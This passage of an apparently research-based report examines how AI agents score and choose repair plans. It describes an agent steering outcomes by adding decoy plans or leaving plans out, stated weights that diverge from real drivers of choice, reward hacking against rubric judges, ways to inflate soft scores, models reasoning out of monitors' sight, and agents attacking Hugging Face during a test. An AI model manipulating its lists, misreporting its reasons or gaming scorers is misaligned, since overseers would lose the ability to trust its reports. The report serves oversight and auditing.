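A new plan could carry information about a database too. Suppose plan D restores last night's backup, and its risk is 10% because the agent has just found damage in the backup files. If plan A relies on the same files, its risk is probably higher than its estimated 5%. But the agent should then correct plan A's estimate and say why. In the worked example, none of the estimates changed.

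Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* argues from scarcity. A woman slightly prefers one of two hats, but buys the other after seeing a second copy of her favorite in the shop, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty reproduces this choice by giving rareness a weight of 0.6 and, once the copy appears, rating the other hat six times as high for rareness. This is reasonable, but it changes a judgment about the hats, so it doesn't justify a reversal when every judgment stays the same, as in Belton and Gear's example. Scarcity also matters little to an agent that will carry out only one plan, since a second copy of plan C on the list doesn't make the first less useful.

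Saaty's better argument is that fixed standards suit people who know the field. Someone who has eaten in few restaurants can only compare the ones on offer, and a new restaurant may rightly change that person's standards. The people overseeing an agent's first database repair may be in the same position, but after several hundred repairs they should be able to say what an hour or a point of risk is worth.

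### Methods that reverse and methods that don't

Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, report that researchers have found rank reversals in simple additive scoring, TOPSIS, ELECTRE and several other methods. They recommend scales that don't depend on which options are listed. For an additive score, that means using fixed reference values.

Adding a plan can change the winner under TOPSIS because its imaginary best and worst plans depend on the list. With the original three plans and the same weights, classical TOPSIS ranks plan C first, by 0.638 to 0.627 for plan B. After plan D is added, plan B wins by 0.735 to 0.681. The same useless plan therefore helps plan A under one method and plan B under another.

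ELECTRE compares two plans at a time, so plan D need not affect its comparison of plans A and C. But combining the comparisons into a ranking can be difficult, because they can form a circle in which the first plan beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

A weighted product avoids the problem by comparing plans through ratios. For each criterion, it divides one plan's value by the other's and raises the ratio to the power of the criterion's weight. It then multiplies the results. Plan C beats plan A by a factor of 1.20 and plan B by 1.32, and neither calculation involves a third plan. But this formula treats a cut in risk from 10% to 5% as equal to a cut from 2% to 1%, although the first prevents five times as many losses. A plan with no risk would also beat every other plan, whatever it cost.

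### When the agent writes the list

The classic examples assume that someone else supplies the options, but an agent usually writes its own list. On local scales, it can therefore determine the winner by choosing which plans to list, without misstating any number.

Plan C wins from the original list, and adding plan D makes plan A win. The agent can instead make plan B win by adding a plan E that is identical to plan B except that a contractor does the work for $1,000. The cost scale then runs from $100 to $1,000, so the $100 difference between plans B and C has little effect on their scores. Plan B scores 68.1, plan C 67.8 and plan A 50. An auditor who checked every estimate and every sum would find nothing wrong in any of these records.

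Shops use a similar trick on people. Saaty describes customers who think a $300 product is too expensive beside a $150 one. When the seller adds a similar product at a much higher price, the $300 one looks like good value. An agent told to list at least four plans may add a poor one just to reach four, and this affects the totals in the same way as if the agent had meant to change the winner.

Software could delete dominated plans before scoring, which would remove plans D and E. It would not remove a plan that takes 2 hours, has a 10% risk and costs $90, because no other plan is as cheap and so none dominates it. Adding this plan to the original list gives plan A a score of 76.8 and plan C a score of 59.5.

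Leaving a plan out is a more serious problem. Suppose a standby copy of the database would allow a repair in 3 hours, with a 0.5% risk and a cost of $150. At the overseers' prices, this plan comes to $325 in total, less than half as much as plan C. If the agent doesn't list it, no scale, weight or formula can make it win, yet the record of the other plans can still be completely accurate. The agent may have overlooked the standby copy, or thought of it and dropped it before starting the table.

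### How language models react to other options

Code that scores plans from measured quantities can keep plan D from affecting plan A's score, but if a language model reads the whole list before scoring, plan D may change the score it gives plan A.

The most direct evidence comes from *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. In the main tasks, Jev had to identify what a customer wanted, for example from a bank. The researchers first offered it the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. When Jev's probabilities for the first two were close, adding even an unrelated news topic typically changed the odds between them by a factor of about 1.2. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed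 the odds by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

Most of these shifts were too small to change the outcome. Across all the banking questions, the top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases after an ordinary third label was added, and in 15% after a paraphrase was added. Some of these changes may be noise, since Jev's answers to the same question vary. Accuracy hardly changed. But the shifts grew as the list got longer, and with 255 options, most of them unrelated, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.8.

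The shop's trick would not have worked on Jev in this test, because adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer instead of making it more attractive. But the options were labels for a text, not plans with competing merits, so an agent choosing a repair could react differently.

The order of the options also matters. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a small experiment in which six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shopped from lists of three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model, although the smallest of these effects may be due to chance. Having the highest rating had a much larger effect, raising the chance by 74 to 98 points. The small Qwen models in Boresta and colleagues' hospital study, by contrast, often chose whichever option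 came first, so putting the favourite last would not work for every model.

Asking about each option separately makes the other options irrelevant, but it may also make the final choice less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about every label, adding labels had almost no effect on the answers. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list.

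Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, had models from 2023 judge which of 40 objects a car's passengers would need in 23 situations, such as a trip to a park in the rain. When asked to rank all 40 at once, GPT-4 gave a usable answer in only seven situations. When it compared objects in pairs and code counted the wins, the resulting ranking matched 85% of a model user's preferences, against 67% when it scored each object alone. Much of that gap may come from ties, which counted as errors. Scoring each object alone did better on another measure, which also penalised ranking objects differently when the user considered them equally useful.

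Comparing plans in pairs doesn't fully stop the list of options from affecting the winner. If the model's preferences form a cycle (it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), adding a plan that beats one of these and loses to another can decide which plan wins the most comparisons.

### Checking the list

An auditor can look for rank reversals by removing each plan in turn and ranking the rest again. With plans A to D on local scales, removing plan D puts plan C back in first place, so plan A's win depends on a plan that finished last. The original list of three also fails the check, because removing plan B produces a tie.

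The check can miss a second decoy. If the agent lists two plans with a 10% risk and either one is removed, the other still stretches the scale and plan A still wins. Code could try every list of two or more plans, since five plans make only 26 such lists. But on local scales this would raise too many alarms. With only two plans, one scores 100 and the other 0 on each criterion, however small the difference, so plans A and B tie at 50. It's simpler to fix the scales or the prices.

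When plans are ranked by adding up stored scores on fixed scales, removing a losing plan can't change the winner, so recalculating the totals would reveal nothing. It is more useful to have the model score the remaining plans again. If its estimate of plan A's risk drops from 5% to 3% whenever plan D is absent, the estimate depends on which other plans are in the list. The auditor needs to repeat the scoring several times, with the plans in different orders, to distinguish this from ordinary variation.

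Overseers can also require certain plans on every list. An obvious choice is "do nothing", which shows whether any repair is worthwhile, but on a local scale it can act as a decoy. If leaving a failing disk alone takes no time, costs nothing and carries a 20% risk, adding that option to the original list makes plan A win with 76.8, against 56.7 for plan C. At fixed prices, doing nothing totals $2,500 and plan C still wins.

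"Ask a person" is another plan worth requiring, but it is harder to score because its result depends on the person's answer. At $37.50 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $75, the same as plan C's lead over plan B. Waiting that long just to have someone choose between those two would gain nothing, unless the person might correct an estimate or know of a better plan.

None of these checks will find the standby copy if nobody lists it, so the overseers also need plans from a second source, such as another model, a colleague or the company's own repair manual. The second source should see the task but not the agent's list, because the list might narrow its search. Drexler's open agency also has several models propose plans, though copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. The record should include the source of each plan so that overseers can count how often an outside plan beats the agent's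 best one at the same prices. A high count would show that the agent's lists are too narrow, even if every score in them is right.

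## Do the stated scores and weights reflect what drives the agent's choice?

A language model can give "data loss" a weight of 0.5 and still choose plans as if data loss mattered much less. Researchers can check this stated weight against an inferred weight, which they estimate from many of the model's choices. In the experiments so far, the stated and inferred weights usually agree in direction, but they often imply different deciding factors for a particular choice. Some influences on the model's choices aren't among the criteria.

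### Inferring weights from choices

To infer weights, researchers offer the model many pairs of options, record which one it picks each time, and find the weights that best predict its picks. For database repairs, they would fit a formula such as

log-odds of choosing X over Y = a × (hours X saves) + b × (points of risk X avoids) + c × (dollars X saves)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing X to the chance of choosing Y, so they are zero when the agent is equally likely to pick either. This is a logistic regression, which estimates the coefficients a, b and c.

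Suppose an agent states the usual weights of 0.3 for time, 0.5 for data loss and 0.2 for cost, which imply that an hour is worth $37.50 and a percentage point of risk $125. But the coefficients estimated from its choices are 0.15 per hour, 0.3 per point and 0.004 per dollar. Dividing the first two by the third shows that the agent chooses as if an hour were worth $37.50, as stated, but a point only $75. Multiplying each coefficient by the range of its criterion (eight hours, four points and $200) gives 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8, which become weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 when rescaled to sum to 1.

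With those weights, plan A scores 62.5 and plan C scores 50. Given a choice between the two, the agent would take plan A about 60% of the time. A record in which plan C wins because of a weight of 0.5 on data loss would make this agent look more cautious than it is.

Only the ratios between the coefficients affect the prices. The coefficients' overall size depends on how consistently the agent chooses. If all three coefficients doubled, the prices would stay the same, but the agent would pick plan A over plan C about 69% of the time.

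Every pair should involve a trade-off, and the criteria should vary independently. An agent's past repairs may not be good enough, because if the quick plans were nearly always the risky ones, the regression can't separate the effects of speed and risk. Boresta and colleagues also include a term for which option came first, since order alone can sway a model. Researchers need fewer pairs when they can see the probability the model gives each answer, because a choice made with 98% probability carries more information than one made with 52%. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate five weights from just 16 decisions.

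*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar regression to scores instead of choices. The researchers, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, created 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, reputation, daily rate and other features. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the candidate's chance of being hired on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum of the features accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible model reached only 93%. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no history on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and having the wrong skills lowered it by 0.7.

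An additive formula can therefore describe a model's scoring quite well even when nobody has given the model one, though it may not be the formula a reader would expect. Gemini marked developers down for charging less than the client offered as well as for charging more, apparently because it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. A record that gives the cheapest plan 100 for cost would misdescribe an agent that marks cheap plans down. Gemini's weights also changed with the task. It relied more on matching skills and on social and demographic features when it ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time.

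### Can models report their own weights?

Testing this fairly requires weights that a model couldn't guess from common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 agents who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor choosing a refrigerator. They gave each agent random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models the weights.

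Both models learned the preferences well. The weights inferred from their choices between new options correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature when choosing for a given agent. The stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the result.

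Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights correctly for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They also tested them on 100 new agents whose preferences the models had not been taught. For these, the models relied on their existing ideas about what, for example, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The table gives the correlation between stated and inferred weights before and after this training.

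| Preferences | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement on native preferences is the most useful result for overseers because it suggests that a developer could train an agent to report artificial weights, whose correct values are known, and get more accurate reports of its real ones. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

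These correlations may overstate how much a reader would learn from the stated weights. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that got every sign right but reported the same size for every weight would still reach a correlation of 0.87. The overseers of a database already know that data loss is bad, so they want to know how bad the agent considers it compared with an hour's delay. A correlation of 0.75 doesn't establish that the model can report this accurately.

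The models in the experiment also couldn't see their own choices when they reported their weights. An agent filling in a score record writes both in the same document, so it can easily make them agree. That agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between separate conversations.

### Recitation or introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Training on the choices might instead have led the models to describe the preferences accurately without inspecting how they decided.

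Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence for introspection in language models is generally too weak. For a report to count as introspection, they say, it must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just use them in its calculations. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well. In the other, models had to detect when researchers tampered with their internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often could, but they also reported tampering when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with some concept.

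Singh and colleagues did not retest the experiment with Macbeth and Thor, and they say it has strong controls against guessing from the input. Their reservation, which Plunkett and colleagues also raise, is that the models may be reciting stored knowledge.

An accurate recitation is good enough for many purposes, such as learning how an agent generally trades time against risk. But a recited weight would be the same in every repair. Suppose an agent normally gives data loss plenty of weight, but a manager's message about a deadline leads it to ignore the risk once. If the agent recites its weights from a stored description, it would still record a weight of 0.5 for data loss that day.

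Atkinson and colleagues looked for a physical difference between reports that share a cause with the choices and reports that don't. They repeated the training on invented characters with Qwen3 32B, an open model whose internal workings they could inspect. An early version already chose well. The weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with its stated weights. In a later version these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and in two of them the stated and inferred weights were somewhat negatively correlated. A developer who tests only whether an agent chooses sensibly will therefore learn little about whether its stated weights are right.

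Atkinson and colleagues next estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones trained on the same characters. On a measure where 1 means the two tasks used the parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of their behaviour.

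This is decent evidence that some self-reports draw on the same internal mechanisms as the choices they describe. But auditors can't yet use the method to test an agent. The two groups overlap, so a low result for one model means little, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. The preferences were also designed to be simple weighted sums.

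### The reason for one choice

An investigator looking into a lost database wants to know what drove the agent's choice of that particular repair. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports probably the closest test so far of whether a score record could show this.

Models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and each was better than the other on at least one. In one version, the model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most. In the other, the same model, in a fresh conversation, scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive the difference between the options was. Code then added up the scores in favour of each option, much as it would in a score record.

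Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the model's choices on 100 new ones. Each problem appeared in several versions. The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices correctly, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. So the models had priorities, but they were not very good at stating them. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one that contributed most in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Scoring every attribute separately did no better, at 61.3%.

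The next table gives the percentage of matches for each model, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Names one attribute, without reasoning | Names one attribute, with reasoning | Scores all four, without reasoning | Scores all four, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.8 | 63.5 | 42.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.3 | 69.0 | 45.7 | 67.7 |
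| Ministral 3 14B | 56.3 | 43.6 | 62.8 | 62.7 |

Reasoning before answering mostly helped the GPT-5 and Qwen models. The reasoning version of Ministral did worse at naming an attribute, but reasoning may not be the cause, because that version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

A model could reach much of the 61% by chance, because few attributes can favour the chosen option. If the levels were drawn evenly, each option was better on exactly one attribute in about a quarter of the problems, so only one attribute could be named in favour of the choice. A model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the regression roughly half the time. The 61% may also understate how often the stated reasons were truthful. Freedman and Toni took the deciding attribute from the option that the regression predicted, so when the model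 picked the other option, even a truthful reason would usually count as a mismatch. Among the choices that the regression predicted correctly, at most 76% of the named attributes can have matched.

When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in no more than 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes blindly. They also did much better when one attribute clearly stood out in the regression. The attribute they named differed from the regression's top attribute 11% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top attribute stood out most, compared with 42% in the quarter where the top two were closest.

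That pattern is unhelpful to overseers, who are most likely to question close decisions. At the overseers' prices, plan C beats plan B because avoiding $125 worth of risk and saving $100 together outweigh $150 worth of extra time. An agent could easily name the lower cost as its main reason when the risk had influenced it more, or the reverse.

When the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one the regression identified, the regression was usually the better guide to what would change the model's choice. In 314 such cases, deleting the information about the regression's attribute reversed the choice 59% of the time. Deleting the information about the named attribute reversed it 36% of the time, so the stated reason was still far from meaningless.

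Scoring each attribute did make the answers more repeatable. When the researchers reordered the problem or asked again, two sets of scores implied the same choice 84% of the time, while two direct choices agreed 73% of the time. But the more repeatable answers were no closer to the regression. An agent could therefore give an auditor nearly the same numbers five times and be wrong about the reason for its choice each time.

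People tend to weight an attribute without considering how much the options differ on it, and the scores also help test whether models do the same. When two options have the same level on an attribute, it can't affect the choice, so its score should be zero. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 without reasoning, and Ministral with reasoning, gave these tied attributes a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging around 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that did differ. With reasoning, the GPT-5 and Qwen models almost never made this mistake. An agent that doesn't reason first might similarly give cost a weight of 0.2 even if all three repairs cost $200.

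Freedman and Toni repeated the test with plans for protecting a hospital's computers. These plans are closer to an agent's and had six attributes, including speed of deployment and continuity of service. When the models answered without reasoning, the regression predicted 85% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89% of Qwen3's, while the attributes the models named matched 64% and 56% of the time. Qwen3's scores matched only 43% of the time.

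These problems were all artificial, with two options and three verbal levels instead of hours and dollars, and none of the models was a leading one when the study appeared. Today's best models may well do better, since GPT-5-mini did better than the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Atkinson and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models reported more accurately to begin with. But a record from an agent like these is better evidence about several hundred repairs than about one. If the named reason is wrong four times out of ten and the errors are random, the most common reason in 300 records is probably the most common real one, but the reason given for any single repair is little more than a plausible guess.

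### Influences that are not criteria

Averaging helps only with random errors, and some of the errors aren't random. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models recommend one of five invented hotels and explain the choice in one or two sentences. They randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, reviews, chain affiliation, environmental certificate and place in the list, and collected more than 61,000 responses.

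A top rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. The researchers also counted how often each model's explanations mentioned each attribute. The rank correlation between mentions and actual importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. The explanations were therefore a fair guide to the models' general priorities, as the stated weights were in the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues.

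The exceptions were systematic. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total importance, more than whether it belonged to a chain, but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by about 26 percentage points, nearly as much as the average effect of cutting the price from $249 to $129. Brand, by contrast, appeared in 55% of one model's reasons but accounted for only 2.0% of the importance across the models.

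An explanation of one or two sentences has no room for minor influences, so brevity may explain some of the failures to mention list position. It is a weaker explanation for the mentions of brand. Asking for the reason before the choice changed the effect of each attribute by no more than 0.8 percentage points, so requiring an agent to write its reasons first may do little to make those reasons the ones that drive its choice, at least when they are this short.

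A score record could have the same gap, because it has columns only for the stated criteria and other things can affect the choice. List position is the best-documented example, but there are probably others. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* suggests that a model may give extra weight to whatever the prompt describes at greatest length. If an agent's notes contain a page about the safety of plan C and a line about plan A, the length of the notes could influence the choice while the table shows the 1% risk as the reason.

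The hiring study found an influence that even the average weights didn't show. Candidates' names had almost no effect on Gemini's scores overall, so a list of its weights would show nothing wrong. But Gemini applied slightly different weights to different groups. Having no history on the platform lowered scores about 6% more for men with Arabic-sounding names than for men with European names, while having too little experience lowered them about 3% less. These differences are small and partly cancel out, but a single list of weights would hide larger ones too.

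Models may also need the table less for their thinking than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test solved problems of about six minutes at most.

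Comparing three repair plans is much easier than that, so a leading model could probably settle on plan C before it wrote the first number in the table. The test shows that models can do this kind of work without showing it, but it doesn't measure how often agents do so when they have a table to fill in.

### Letting code choose

One way to address these doubts is to have code choose the plan using the overseers' weights. The code then applies the stated 0.5 weight for data loss, but the scores are still open to doubt.

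This is mostly a good trade, because auditors can check estimates of data loss against the results of past repairs. The only check on a claim about what decided a choice is a regression, which is itself an approximation.

If code chooses the plan by adding up the agent's scores, the agent will sometimes carry out a plan it would not have chosen. In 76.7% of cases in Freedman and Toni's test, adding up a model's own scores gave the option that the regression predicted, so code would have gone against the model's usual preference in roughly a quarter of cases. The problems had no correct answers, so the test can't show whether the code or the model would have chosen better.

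Influences that are not criteria can also affect the choice by changing the scores. If an agent tends to judge whatever plan it lists first as a little safer, listing plan B first could have the same effect as deliberately understating its risk, even though every weight in the record would still be correct.

Auditors can look for this with the kind of regression Hoffmann and colleagues used. They would have the agent estimate the risk of many plans in shuffled order, then test whether the estimates depend on anything that shouldn't matter, such as a plan's position or price. Ratings without units are harder to check. If the agent gives plan B a 4 out of 5 for how easy it would be to undo, the auditor can test whether the 4 depends on the plan's position, but has no later result to compare it with.

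The agent's own weights still matter when code picks the plan, because carrying out the plan involves many smaller choices that nobody scores. During the ten hours of plan C, the agent might consider an extra backup check that takes 20 minutes and lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. At the overseers' prices, the check is worth $18.75 and costs $12.50 in time, so the agent should run it. An agent that acts as if a percentage point of risk were worth $75 would value the check at $11.25 and skip it.

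## What happens when agents are rewarded for good scores?

An agent can gain a lot from giving its plan flattering scores if they are used and not just filed, for example if software approves any plan with a stated risk below 3%, or if developers use the totals as a reward in training. The scores then affect what happens as well as describing the plan, so the agent can benefit by reporting better scores without improving the plan.

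This can happen without any intent to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several answers to one task, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average. Suppose an agent writes 16 score records for the database repair, and its honest estimates of plan B's risk vary between 1.5% and 2.5%. If safer-looking records earn more reward, training reinforces whatever led to the 1.5%. The estimates will tend to drift down over many rounds, and once they fall below 1.4%, plan B beats plan C. A company that never retrains its agent can cause a slower drift by keeping whichever prompts get the most plans approved.

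*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) illustrates the difference between reading data and acting on them with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of death records, applied in hindsight, would have flagged him in 1988. But if Shipman had known about the check and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it, since he seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

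### Hospital targets and four ways to game a score

The paper is mainly about targets for the English health service. From 2001, the government condensed about 50 measures into a star rating for each organisation, such as a hospital or ambulance service. It published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs.

Reported performance improved. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But while official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, only 77% of patients surveyed reported this.

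The tricks behind such gaps fall into four groups, and an agent could use a version of each:

| Way to a better score | In the English health service | In the database repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating soft scores, which depend on judgement or on figures nobody checks | Some ambulance services "corrected" response times to just under the eight-minute target | The agent puts a 2% risk at 1.3% |
| Satisfying the wording of a criterion | To get patients into a "bed" within 12 hours, a hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | The plan includes a backup, but nobody tests whether it can be restored |
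| Neglecting what is not scored | An eye department saw new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments | The agent saves an hour by not warning the teams that use the database |
| Exploiting the habits of whoever scores | Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period in which officials measured waiting times | The agent writes a page in praise of its preferred plan because the scorer favours long descriptions |

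The neglected follow-up appointments did the most harm of these, with at least 25 patients losing their vision over two years. An agent that writes its own list of plans can also change which plan wins by adding extra plans to the list, without manipulating any individual score.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. The targets probably still did some good. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes Nicholas Timmins's later verdict that the targets undoubtedly worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Gaming and real progress can happen together, which is partly why gaming is hard to detect.

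An agent can exploit a scorer more easily if it knows how the scorer works. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

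### Training against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an output. Developers use rubrics to train models on questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice. A judge, usually another model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

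A rubric here is an additive score in which each criterion scores 0 or 1. Experiments with rubrics are therefore the closest evidence on what might happen to an agent trained on its score records.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The rewards came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the original model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

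Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. In the science run, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The stronger judge helped a great deal, but all three panel members still rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science throughout training.

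The judges gave undeserved credit because they read the criteria loosely. In 36% of 53,447 cases, a criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. A judge might make this mistake with a criterion such as "takes a backup and tests that it can be restored" by giving full credit for the backup alone. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had left out or only implied, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

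A judge that reads the rubric correctly can still miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the decline, though they haven't tested that by changing the rubrics.

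In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judges' biases by introducing some deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. Across two sets of tasks, the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to come across it.

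The model began exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On tasks about following instructions, it began exploiting favoured words around step 116 and self-praise around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had been slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise had been much less common in them. This suggests that an agent's sensible habits may be the first to go wrong. If careful plans usually contain cautious language, a scorer that favours such language will be right at first, but training may then produce cautious language without careful planning.

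Exploiting the judge also made the model perform worse. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the planted bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with it.

### How the gap between judges grows

A developer who watches only the training judge's scores will see steady progress throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked this progress with a second judge. Every 20 training steps, they had both judges grade the same answers to benchmark questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge that didn't affect training.

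For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit.

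The widening of the gap is better evidence of gaming than its size. If one judge were just more generous, it would give higher scores throughout, and the two lines would rise and fall together. The gap probably widens because a model can earn reward early on by getting better at the task, but as those improvements become harder to find, it becomes easier to earn reward from criteria that only the training judge would credit. The rising share of rejected credits in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues fits this explanation. However, both teams trained only one model per setting, and the stronger judges can also make mistakes.

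Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns what the rubric is for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't show which criteria the model is gaming.

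### From graded answers to self-scored plans

In these experiments the model wrote an answer and something else scored it. An agent that fills in a score record does both, so it can write a smaller number without having to find a weakness in a judge. This should make soft scores easier to inflate than in the rubric experiments, but nobody seems to have published a test of an agent trained on score records it filled in itself.

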